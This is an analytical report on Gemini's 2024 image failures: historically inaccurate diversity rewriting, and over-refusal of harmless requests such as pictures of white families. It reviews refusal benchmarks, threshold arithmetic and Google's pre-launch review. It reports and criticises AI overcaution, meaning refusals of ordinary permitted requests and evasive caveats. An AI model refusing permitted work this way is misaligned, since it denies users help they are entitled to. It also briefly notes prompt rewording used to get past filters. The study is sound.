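Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but made little difference on gender, a better result than the team's verdict suggests. With retrieved facts, race accuracy was higher than without any diversity instruction, and race divergence was lower, at 15.0 and 14.4 per cent compared with 19.0. The facts therefore corrected some of DALL-E 3's own errors as well as those the instruction caused. For gender, the language model's memory worked about as well as Wikipedia.

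The retrieval result probably overstates how well the method works. The program searched with the same kinds of queries that the team had used to label the benchmark, so it could find much of the same evidence that the labels were based on, including any mistakes in that evidence. Retrieval also adds a search and more language-model work to every request, which makes a free chatbot more expensive to run. Because all of DoFaiR's prompts are historical, the experiment doesn't test whether the same system would still vary the people in pictures of someone walking a dog.

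### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Huang and colleagues proved that accuracy and diversity conflict under certain conditions. They measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when it gives every answer equally often. If each question has k possible answers and the model is right a fraction a of the time, its entropy score can be at most

−[ (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a ] / log k

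With four racial groups to choose from, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time can score at most 0.31 for diversity, and one that is always right scores 0. This is because each question has only one correct answer, so any variety in the answers comes from mistakes.

But the proof applies only when the same questions measure both accuracy and diversity. A system that draws white men for the 1850s Senate and a wide range of people for dog walkers does not contradict it. The team's own tests used separate questions, measuring accuracy with US statistics, such as which group had the highest employment rate, and fairness with everyday scenarios in which race and gender should not affect the answer. GPT-4o scored 75.1 out of 100 on accuracy and 97.3 on fairness.

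Image models did much worse on the factual questions. DALL-E 3, the best of the four tested, showed the correct gender 58.4 per cent of the time and the correct race 30.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. This is a good reason to make the decision in a language model before the image model starts work.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prompt on the same systems. Of the 60 prompts in its benchmark, DivBench, 20 are open, such as "farmer" and "CEO", and 40 imply a gender or a race, such as "pope" and "samurai". The team generated 100 images for each prompt and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, so it falls when a system adds people who should not be there. Recall is the share of the possible groups that appear, so it falls when the pictures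 are too uniform.

Most of the unmodified models had high precision and low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but was more likely than the others to add the wrong people, which fits earlier reports that it generated Black soldiers in Nazi Germany. The team then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. This increased diversity but also changed people like the pope.

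Another correction used Llama 3, Meta's open language model, to fill in the gender and descent of the person described in each prompt. The system repeated this step several times and wrote the majority result into the prompt. This context-aware rewriting had higher precision and recall than all the other methods, including the random correction and the unmodified model.

That is the best evidence that the trade-off comes mostly from using a blunt instruction. A single rule for all prompts has to sacrifice either variety or accuracy, but a system that first works out what each prompt implies can improve both. The evidence is still fairly thin, because the test used only sixty prompts, AI models labelled the results, and some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. For example, it lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that imply a race. Better rewriting also can't remove the conflict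 between variety and accuracy when the historical record is uncertain or a prompt has more than one reasonable reading.

### Deciding when to treat groups differently

The same problem occurs in text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) opens with Gemini's soldiers as an example of failing to distinguish fair differentiation from harmful prejudice. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reviewed in the paper, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups the same. A developer who relied on those benchmarks could therefore make a model worse at history without lowering its fairness scores.

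In late 2024, the team tested ten language models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions it had written. In half of the questions, the right answer depends on a real difference between groups, such as which religious headwear an employer must accommodate. In the other half, the groups should be treated alike. The difference awareness score is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The contextual awareness score falls when the model distinguishes between groups in the other half. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on either measure.

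Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could change its answer to neither sex when the prompt included an instruction to be fair. Instructions to notice differences led models to distinguish between groups even where they should not. Wang and colleagues concluded that no single prompt is likely to be enough for a model to identify when different treatment is appropriate. In that generation of models, the more capable ones were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness.

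This is consistent with DivBench's success with rewriting. Llama 3 had to answer a specific question about each prompt, whereas Wang's experiments used the same general instructions for every question. The instruction extracted from Gemini was also general.

Some of the newest methods are more sophisticated but still don't address history directly. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system that searches a hand-built collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures for the five most relevant to a request. GPT-4o uses those facts to rewrite the prompt, then scores the rewrite for bias and cultural fit. The system makes up to five attempts and accepts a rewrite only if it scores well and stays close in meaning to the original. Like FairPro, it keeps any race or gender that the user stated and varies the rest.

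The developers tested the method on eight image generators, using 100 prompts about 50 occupations. It made the pictures more balanced overall, but results got worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the developers blamed on safety filters and conflicting cultural cues. Like FairPro, the method would have trouble with the senator prompt. It aims for an even split when a user states no race or gender, and its collection covers stereotypes and cultural practices, not Senate membership. The similarity check would probably miss the error, because "a Black woman senator" is close in meaning to "a senator".

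In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the image model's internal processing and leave the prompt unchanged. To find where stereotypes enter a picture, they ran a model on two prompts from the same starting noise, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much closer the first picture came to the second. A few layers had most of the influence. FairFlow adds a learned adjustment for gender or race at those layers during only part of the generation process.

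FairFlow can correct a skew that the image model adds after the text stage, which a prompt rewriter may miss. In the team's tests on two open models, it increased diversity while preserving image quality and the meaning of the prompt, but these tests also focused on occupations. It gives developers more precise control over who appears, but they would still need something like DivBench's language-model step to decide which prompts to change.

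A correction can also affect attributes it does not target. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues point out in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* that reducing ethnicity or age bias can make gender bias better or worse. DoFaiR scored race and gender on separate sets of records, so it would not detect whether an instruction about race also changed the balance of men and women.

Another option is to let the user choose. *T-DIG* (2026) introduces a system that lets users name what should vary between images generated from the same prompt, such as the background, artistic style or clothing. The system isn't specific to demographics, but a chatbot could offer race and gender in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite a precedent in machine translation, where a translator can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence whose pronoun has no gender. Letting the user choose would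 suit a request for "a pope", since one user may want a historical portrait and another may want to imagine a future pope.

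## Why Gemini refused harmless requests

Users who specified a race ran into refusals, the other fault Raghavan named. A rule for varying the people in a picture does not explain these refusals. They could have come from the chat model's training, its instructions or the filters around it.

### Which requests Gemini declined

The most systematic test in the press was Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*. Its reporters put five prompts to four chatbots, naming white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people in turn. Gemini responded as follows:

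| Request | White | Black, Asian and Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | Refused | Refused, but offered images celebrating the group |
| Picture of a family | Refused | Drew the family |
| The group's achievements, in text | Objected, then gave a list | Answered without a disclaimer |
| Images celebrating the group's diversity and achievements | Objected, then showed other groups | Showed the group |
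| Significant people in American history | Gave a list with a caveat | Answered without a disclaimer |

Gemini refused to make a plain picture of a person regardless of which race the reporters named. Its responses varied by race in the alternative it offered and in how it handled requests for family pictures.

Users found the same difference with other subjects. DIGIT described a post in which Gemini drew a Black couple as a king and queen but declined to draw a white couple. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* described another in which it drew a Black scientist and a Hispanic scientist but not a white one. Changing "white" to "Caucasian" or "European" did not help, so a block on the word "white" can't have been the whole cause.

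Gemini's stated reasons for refusing were inconsistent. When Fox Business asked for a picture of a white family, the reply cited a policy against images that could perpetuate stereotypes or be used as deepfakes. A user on X who made the same request was told that Gemini could not specify ethnicity or race, but it then drew a Black family. Gemini refused to celebrate white achievements on the grounds that the media had historically favoured white people. The language model probably generated these replies itself, since a fixed filter usually returns a fixed message, so they are poor evidence of what triggered the refusals.

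### What the screenshots can establish

Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reported that its own tests did not reproduce the difference users had found, and that some journalists had seen Gemini refuse requests for images of Black people as well as white people. The posts on X were also a skewed sample. Fortune (2024) reproduced one that proposed a "new game" of trying to get Gemini to produce a picture of a Caucasian male.

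Selection of this kind can create the appearance of a double standard. Suppose Gemini had refused 30 per cent of all requests for couples at random, regardless of race. A user who asked for a white couple and then a Black one would be refused the first and given the second 21 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7). If 1,000 people tried it, about 210 would have screenshots that seemed to show a double standard.

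The same system would give another 210 people the reverse result, drawing a white couple but refusing to draw a Black one. Neither Fox Business nor Engadget reported such a case, though critics of Gemini had little reason to look for one. Fox Business repeated its questions and got similar answers each time. The asymmetry was therefore most likely real, but its size is unknown. Even five refusals in five independent attempts would show only that the true refusal rate was at least about 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A single refusal would show only that the rate was at least 5 per cent.

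A usable estimate would require perhaps 100 attempts per group, all made on the same day with prompts that differed only in the group named. No one outside Google seems to have published such a test before the shutdown.

### How over-refusal arises

A chat model learns to refuse requests by training on examples. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models describes how the company made these examples. Policy experts, engineers and language models wrote queries likely to draw out harmful answers. Google tested Gemini on these queries and, wherever it found a risk, created more fine-tuning examples of a desirable response. It produced many of them by having a language model revise answers to follow Google's content policy.

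If most training examples that mention race call for a refusal, a model can do well in training by treating racial terms as a sign to refuse. To learn to tell a hateful request from a request for a picture of a family, it needs plenty of harmless examples that use the same words. Google has not published Gemini's training data, so it isn't clear whether it included enough of them.

Experiments on other models show how closely refusals can depend on wording. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes image-generating models that were trained to refuse pictures of feet. They refused most prompts that contained the word "feet", but all but one never refused when the prompt used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a small pyrotechnic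 charge but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

Naming a group can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, a related model, Llama-3-8B, declined to write anything that might seem discriminatory.

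Those models were most cautious about minorities, whereas Gemini was most cautious about white people. Sensitivity to racial terms explains why Gemini might refuse a request that named a race, but not why "white" was the term most likely to trigger a refusal. One possible reason is that people who use "white" to emphasize race are often writing about white supremacy, so the word may have appeared more often in the examples that called for a refusal. Gemini's hidden diversity instruction is a less convincing explanation, because a picture of a Chinese couple breaks a rule of equal representation as much as a picture of a white couple.

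How readily a model refuses also depends on how its developer weighs harmful answers against needless refusals. Let p be the probability that answering a request would do harm, and suppose the developer counts a harmful answer as 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. The expected loss is 100p for answering and 1 − p for refusing, so refusing has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A model tuned to that standard would refuse a type of request that was harmless 98 times out of 100. If an evaluation counted only harmful answers, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

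Thinking of refusal as a threshold also explains why an overcautious model can seem normal most of the time. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared refusal rates for text prompts with and without a blank image attached. The image did not increase refusals of ordinary instructions, but it greatly increased refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Because the blank image contained no information about the request, an irrelevant change in context was enough to make the model refuse borderline prompts. Small differences of this kind might be why Gemini's desktop and mobile versions handled the same prompt differently.

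Separate filters add mistakes of their own. Gemini's image feature reportedly checked both the rewritten descriptions and the finished pictures, and the chat model could also decline before either check took place. Suppose a request has to pass four checks, each of which wrongly blocks 3 per cent of harmless requests, independently of the others. The share of harmless requests that fail somewhere is

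1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.115,

or 11.5 per cent. Now suppose that each check wrongly blocks 20 per cent of requests that name a race. The total rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, although a team testing any one check would see it stop only one request in five.

The total share of harmless requests refused could range from 20 per cent, if all four checks block the same ones, to 80 per cent, if no two checks block the same one. Checks based on the same company policy probably overlap a good deal, so the total would be below the 59 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. Developers accept these mistaken refusals because using several checks stops more harmful requests. If each check independently misses 20 per cent of harmful requests, only 0.16 per cent get past all four.

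### What "over time" could mean

Raghavan's remark that the model grew more cautious "over time" is puzzling, because a model with fixed weights and instructions doesn't drift by itself. Something must have changed, either in the system or in what people asked of it. Several things could have changed in the three weeks after the launch:

- Google could have installed a newly fine-tuned chat model or prompt rewriter. The *Modal Aphasia* experiments found that refusal rates can vary significantly between runs of the same fine-tuning, so a new version could be more cautious by chance.
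- It could have edited the hidden instructions.
- It could have tightened a filter without touching any model. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of one of the company's later image models complained that it had begun to block pictures of sleepwear. The user suspected a stricter filter but could not confirm it.
- It could have moved more users to a stricter version as part of the experiments that Das suspected.
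- Users could have changed their requests. Once the complaints spread, many more people were asking for pictures by race, and an unchanged system would have refused a larger share of what it received.

The last of these fits Raghavan's wording least well, because he wrote that the model itself had changed.

Some of the refusals seem to come from a hurried block on certain subjects after posts about them went viral. On 21 February, Robertson found that Gemini's desktop version refused to draw German soldiers, Nazi officials and "an American president from the 1800s", although it still drew the senators. It also refused to draw Vikings for another reporter at The Verge but not for Robertson. Such a block can't explain all the refusals, because Crimmins had published examples involving white people that morning, several hours before Google's apology.

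"Over time" could also refer to the months of development. If each round of safety testing adds examples of refusal but few examples of harmless requests, the model becomes more cautious with every round. Gemini would then have been overcautious at launch, and Google could have found the problem beforehand. Google could not have done so if the cause was an emergency change in the final days. It has not specified what changed or when.

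### The contested text answers

Gemini showed the same caution in text answers. When Fox Business asked about the achievements of white people, Gemini replied that focusing on a single racial group could be problematic. It then gave a list in which half the people were not white, including Nelson Mandela, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi. Its list of significant white Americans included Rosa Parks and Oprah Winfrey. In both cases Gemini combined its two faults, adding people who did not fit the request and treating the request as suspect.

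These answers didn't involve an image model or picture filter, so at least part of the problem was in the language model or its instructions. The Tom's Guide article *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also blamed the chat layer between the user and Imagen 2. Its reporter sent prompts about medieval England to ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, and got historically accurate pictures. That test bypassed Gemini, but it checked accuracy rather than refusals.

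Gemini also angered people by evading questions. In one widely shared answer, it would not say whether Elon Musk's posts or Adolf Hitler had harmed society more. The question is easy, but it has the form of a political comparison, and developers commonly train chatbots to stay neutral on those. Neutrality makes sense when comparing two living politicians, but it produces an absurd answer when one of the two is Hitler.

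Google's competitors had some of the same problems. In the Fox Business test, Meta AI refused to draw a white person but drew people of the other races, and then drew a white family. It also declined to name significant white Americans, though it named people from every other group. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot drew white people and white families. But when the reporters asked for images celebrating white people's achievements, Copilot asked for a longer description, and ChatGPT drew planets, books and a large DNA helix, with no people. The reporters gave each system too few prompts to rank them, but the results suggest that common safety training methods were part of the cause.

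### Measuring over-refusal

When Google launched the feature, researchers had only just begun to measure refusals of harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2025) traces this work back to XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 handwritten prompts. Its harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench followed a few months after Gemini's failure, with about 80,000 prompts generated by language models. Both sets cover only text.

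Al Hasan and Biswas used these two benchmarks and two others to test 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They defined the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate as the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Two language models judged the responses. The over-refusal rate ranged from 0.26 per cent for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7 per cent for Airavata, an Indian model.

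Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost unrelated to the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.03. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 11.7 per cent of harmful prompts despite its many refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 per cent of harmful ones. A developer can therefore reduce needless refusals without necessarily making a model less safe. Most of these models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

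OVERT applied the idea to image generators, and its introduction cites Gemini's refusals as an example of the problem. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including violence, privacy and discrimination. They tested five systems on 1,800 of these and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. In the second column of figures, a refusal counts as a safe response.

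| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

The refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the team focused on difficult cases by keeping only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. Imagen 3 refused 68 per cent of the harmless prompts in the sexual content category but only 13 per cent in the discrimination category, which is the closest to Gemini's refusal to depict a white couple.

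DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as often in ChatGPT as through the developer interface. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filtering policies for the general public. If so, most of the difference came from ChatGPT rather than from DALL-E 3 itself. Some refusals also had little to do with danger. In the illegal activities category, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 per cent of the harmless prompts but only 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

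Cheng and colleagues found a strong link between safety and over-refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas found none in text models. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a system that refuses more often automatically gives more safe responses. The OVERT comparison also separates prompts into broad categories, and most of the systems were strict about sexual content and violence whether or not the prompt was harmful. Lowering a given filter's threshold blocks more harmless content along with the harmful, but a better filter would not necessarily face the same trade-off.

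Newer results show that the problem persists at Google. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 neutral prompts to several image models, three times each. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of the requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0 per cent for prompts about race and 29.9 per cent for prompts about religion. One prompt, about a bartender being described after taking a customer's order, failed all three times.

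The team took the prompts from collections of stereotypes and kept those most likely to produce stereotyped pictures, so these rates do not apply to everyday use either. Some of the prompts are also hard to draw, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". In the interactive version, Nano Banana 2 sometimes answered such prompts in text, perhaps because it processed them as questions. But GPT Image 2 produced pictures for nearly all of them, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

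Google now tracks the problem in its text models as "unjustified refusals". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports 10.4 per cent fewer such refusals than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a rise of 0.84 percentage points over the previous version but describes the level as low. Neither gives the rate itself, so outsiders can see whether refusals rose or fell but can't compare Google's models with other companies' models.

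### Reducing needless refusals

One simple remedy is to rewrite the prompt so that it no longer sets off a filter. Cheng and colleagues had a language model do this for two OVERT categories. Imagen 3's refusal rate for harmless prompts fell from 48 to 2 per cent for prompts about illegal activities, but only from 68 to 50.5 per cent for those about sexual content. Human reviewers judged that only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts about illegal activities, and 66 per cent of those about sexual content, kept their original meaning. Rewriting prompts to reduce refusals can therefore reproduce Gemini's other fault, drawing something the user did not ask for.

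Yuan and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains a model to give as much help as is safe, where older training made it choose between a full answer and a refusal. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without risky detail, and a polite refusal that suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, it then earns a reward of

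r = h × s

where h is a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and s is a score from 0 to 1 for safety. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is.

The team tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers safer when the user's intention was unclear. On harmless prompts, the gain in helpfulness was small but statistically significant. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a polite refusal with some safety advice is enough to raise the score.

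Withholding detail hurts people who have a legitimate need for it. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the pyrotechnic question that o3 had answered in full, and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed professional would find GPT-5's answer less useful.

The method might not have fixed Gemini's refusals, because it depends on an accurate safety score. A picture of a white couple is harmless, so drawing it should score 1 for both helpfulness and safety. But if the scoring model wrongly treats racial terms as unsafe and gives the picture only 0.3 for safety, drawing the couple earns 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Offering a harmless alternative that is half as helpful earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so training would favour the alternative. Gemini's replies to Fox Business were similar, declining to provide a picture of a Black person and offering images that celebrated Black achievement.

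## What Google's reviewers looked for and what they missed

Google employees tested Gemini's image generator before the launch and found that it handled race badly. According to former employees, the fault they found was racist stereotyping. The released tool had close to the opposite problem. Perhaps nobody at Google foresaw the historical errors, perhaps testers could have found them with different tests, or perhaps some staff foresaw them and the company launched anyway. More than one of these could be true, because in a company as large as Google, some people may have expected the problem while reviewers never looked for it.

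The evidence for missing tests is the strongest. The evidence for an ignored warning is anonymous but hard to dismiss. Little evidence suggests that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

### Who said that Google was surprised

The most direct claims that Google was surprised came from people outside the company. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, wrote on X that Google "most likely did not anticipate or intend" the historical pictures, according to Tom's Guide. Wong thought it was reasonable for a company with a global audience to vary the people in its pictures. But Wong was guessing from what Gemini had produced.

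Google's executives mostly denied intent. Raghavan wrote that the pictures were not what Google had intended, and in May 2024 Pichai described the episode as good intentions gone awry, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). A company can expect a side effect without wanting it, and neither man said whether anyone at Google had expected this one. Hassabis came closer to addressing this when he spoke of the "nuances" of advanced AI, which Mobile World Live took to mean unexpected outcomes. He was well placed to know, but he was speaking publicly at a trade fair, where he had reason to describe the failure as a surprise because people forgive that more easily than many other explanations.

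Raghavan said that some cases should "clearly" not have shown a range of people, which makes surprise harder to accept as an excuse. If those cases were clear, someone could have listed them in January, although they looked clearer by late February. OpenAI had also publicly warned that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, so a description of the general problem was available to Google's engineers, whether or not they applied it to their own system.

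### What the reviewers reported

WIRED's *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (March 2025) is the most detailed account of the review. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises what WIRED learned about the testing. The summary begins with Bard, which Google wanted within 100 days to rival ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told WIRED about the deadline.

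One former employee said that early versions of Bard produced "comically bad racial stereotypes". When asked for a biography, Bard described anyone with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor and anyone with a Chinese male name as a computer scientist. About 80,000 people helped test Bard. Google's responsible innovation team normally took months to review an AI system, but the company pushed the team to work faster. Its reviewers worked evenings and weekends and still could not keep up with the new models and features.

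Employees who tested the image generator again found stereotypes. For example, the prompt "rapist" tended to produce pictures of dark-skinned people. The testers asked for more time to fix such problems. They also urged the product team to block all pictures of people because they feared the tool would depict some people insensitively, but Google launched it without that block.

These sources are former employees, most of them anonymous, and they have an interest in appearing to have been the careful ones. But they described worrying about something other than images of Black Nazis, which someone inventing a vindication would have claimed to predict. That makes their account more believable as a record of what they were looking for.

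Their remedy would have worked even though their forecast was wrong. Blocking pictures of people would have stopped Gemini from drawing the senators, the soldiers and the popes, and Google eventually imposed such a block itself. So Google disregarded advice that would have prevented the failure, although the advice wasn't a warning about historical accuracy.

The result for "rapist" may also mean that the reviewers tested a different system from the one Google launched. A rewriter that assigned ethnicities evenly would have produced a mixture of people for that prompt, as it did for the mechanic. Android Authority describes the version that employees tested as "uncensored", which might mean that it lacked the later corrections. If so, the reviewers never saw the kind of picture that users got, and with more time they would mainly have found more examples of stereotyping. Alternatively, Google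 may have designed the rewriter to leave prompts about criminals unchanged.

Android Authority infers that Google "seemed to veer too far in the other direction" after hearing the reviewers' complaints. If so, the diversity instruction was a late fix, and late fixes tend to get the least testing. The inference is reasonable, but the summary gives no date for the instruction, and the amount of work Google's employees described to Solana suggests a longer project.

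WIRED also reported that Google overruled people who wanted to delay Bard. Google replied that "no teams that had a role in green-lighting or blocking a launch" had recommended against launching. This denial doesn't cover reviewers who could only advise, so it would be true even if they had objected. It also concerns Bard, so it doesn't settle what happened with the image generator a year later.

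### The claim of an ignored warning

Citing people close to the project, Solana makes a more damaging allegation, that the Gemini team had heard about its "overdiversification" problem before the launch. The same people said the team knew its diversity measures were lowering the quality of even harmless results. If they are right, Google had the information it needed and didn't act on it.

The allegation lacks the details needed to check it. Solana does not say who gave the warning, when, or in what form, and quotes no document. The sources may have given the warning themselves, received it, or heard about it afterwards. They spoke after the failure, when it is easy to remember a vague doubt as a prediction. The article is openly hostile and includes no reply from Google.

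What "overdiversification" meant inside Google is also unclear. Solana takes it to mean erasing white people from history, but an engineer could have used the word for a milder fault, such as the over-grounding that made some of OpenAI's "potato king" images show people. The complaint about harmless results fits the milder meaning. Someone who thought that a request for a mechanic produced too many variations could have warned about overdiversification without considering requests for historical senators.

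Even so, somebody quite likely noticed a problem. When Solana suggested to a person close to the safety work that diversity was in a way the product, the person agreed and said, "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this." The question was leading and the figure is a guess. But a team that spent anything like that much time on the feature must have looked at many of its pictures, and it would be strange if none had looked wrong to anyone. Solana also writes that people from other teams tried to help with Gemini and that Google lost or ignored their efforts.

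Fox Business' *Former Google employee* suggests how warnings could get lost. An anonymous former high-level employee said that reviewers could ask a product team to test for fairness but that the team could refuse. Requests for review came through an online form that sent no alerts and set no deadline unless someone mentioned a coming launch. The source also said that many reviewers had no technical background and that some did not understand how the systems worked.

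The same source alleged that reviewers had judged Bard unsafe, and that the director of responsible innovation edited their responses before passing the product to senior management. The director defended the decision, saying that Bard was a preview and that previews did not typically go through the standard review steps. Google told Fox Business that these were "old claims" from one former employee and that they inaccurately described how it launches AI products.

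Most of this concerns Bard, so it is evidence about Google's habits more than about the image generator. It may also not be independent of WIRED's account, since both describe the same hurried review through former employees, who could be some of the same people. If the description is accurate, it would explain how a warning could exist at Google without reaching anyone who had to respond to it.

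The anonymous accounts seem to contradict each other, but they could be describing the same mistake. Fox Business's source said that Google had stopped caring about fairness in its rush to catch up with ChatGPT, while Solana's sources described a company preoccupied with diversity. Engineers can put a lot of work into a feature that varies the people in pictures while nobody has the authority to insist on testing whether it varies the right ones.

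*Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) also quotes former employees, but they add little about the review. The most prominent, Shaun Maguire, left Google's investment arm in 2019, more than four years before the launch. He said that the pictures did not shock him, which is an opinion about the company's culture and does not show that anyone predicted the pictures of senators.

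According to former employees cited in the article, engineers had to list the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even the smallest software fixes. If so, Google's routine paperwork would have prompted engineers to think about harm to minorities, but it might not have prompted them to ask whether a correction had gone too far.

### Brin's explanation

Unlike most of these sources, Sergey Brin is named. He made his remark about insufficient testing during a question-and-answer session at a San Francisco hackathon, which Ben's Bites transcribed in *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*. Nolan points out that a December 2023 Google paper listed Brin as a "core contributor" to Gemini, so he was closer to the work than his title of co-founder suggests.

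Brin's admission of a fault counts in his favour, but too little testing is one of the less embarrassing faults he could have admitted, since it doesn't mean that the company designed the feature badly or ignored its staff. He introduced the explanation with "I think" and did not describe the tests that Google had run. His remark supports the view that nobody checked for the problem, but it can't rule out an ignored warning, because more thorough testing would also have been the obvious way to check any concern a colleague had raised about historical pictures.

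Brin also said that Google had not "fully understood why it leans left in many cases". In the transcript, he had already moved from the pictures to the text models when he said this, so he was not saying that Google couldn't explain the pictures of senators. Block and Reingold quote the remark as a comment on Gemini in general and contrast it with the accounts of former employees who say they know exactly how the bias arose.

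Brin added that anyone who had tried the text model in the past week should have found it at least 80 per cent better on the test cases Google had covered. He gave no details, but his answer suggests that Google needed only days to assemble useful tests once it knew what to look for.

He also said that red teaming any AI model will turn up "weird corner cases". The misspelt request for a German soldier was arguably one, because the user was trying to get around a filter. But the request for a nineteenth-century senator was an ordinary one in plain English, such as a teacher might type when preparing a lesson.

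### Listing the foreseeable uses

Margaret Mitchell argued in Time that Google could have anticipated such requests by working through how people would use Gemini. Developers would ask who will use a system, for what, and in which contexts, including malicious ones. Mitchell recommends charting these uses, with one row for those most likely to be beneficial and another for those most likely to be harmful. Historical depictions would be an obvious entry. Developers then consider which errors are likely in each context and which groups those errors would harm most.

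Mitchell thinks Google did part of this work well. It foresaw that an image model might show too many white people in neutral or positive situations, and it probably built a component to counter that. But it did not ask in which contexts the component should stay off. Mitchell guesses that the people best able to list foreseeable uses had too little power at Google compared with the engineers.

Mitchell has relevant expertise and an obvious personal interest. She tells readers that she founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, and her remedy would give more influence to people with her skills. She had no inside knowledge of the Gemini review, but the main argument doesn't depend on it, because anyone can judge whether users will ask an image generator for pictures of people from the past.

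The best reply is that almost any use looks foreseeable once it has caused trouble. A general chatbot has thousands of uses, and a team that lists them will tend to start from the failures it remembers. Mitchell's account gives this some support. She suggests that Google prepared for a pro-white bias partly because such a bias would so obviously be a public-relations disaster after its photo software notoriously labelled Black people as gorillas. The same team might have listed doctors, nurses and criminals but left out senators.

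This objection is fair against a list of everything people might do with a chatbot, but much weaker when the developer has made one known change. Google had added a step that varied the people in pictures, so its testers needed to ask when varying them would be wrong. Some cases are easy to think of, such as when the user names a group, asks for a particular person, or describes a setting in which most people were alike. Raghavan gave two of these the day after the shutdown.

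The testers could only have asked that question if they knew about the change. If they had a version of the model without the rewriter, or if Google's teams knew as little about each other's work as Solana's sources claim, the testers would have had no particular reason to try historical prompts. In that case, a description of the system would have helped them more than extra time.

### How many test prompts it would have taken

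Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 names a historical group, and that Gemini gets 90 per cent of those wrong. Both figures are illustrative, since Google has published neither. A random prompt then exposes the fault with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The chance that at least one of 500 random prompts exposes it is

1 − 0.9991⁵⁰⁰ = 0.36,

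or 36 per cent. A team could run all 500 and would more likely than not see nothing wrong. Now suppose that a tester writes two prompts for the purpose, one for a nineteenth-century senator and one for a medieval English king. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.1² = 0.99,

or 99 per cent. The team would need about 5,100 random prompts to do as well.

The advantage survives quite large changes in the assumptions:

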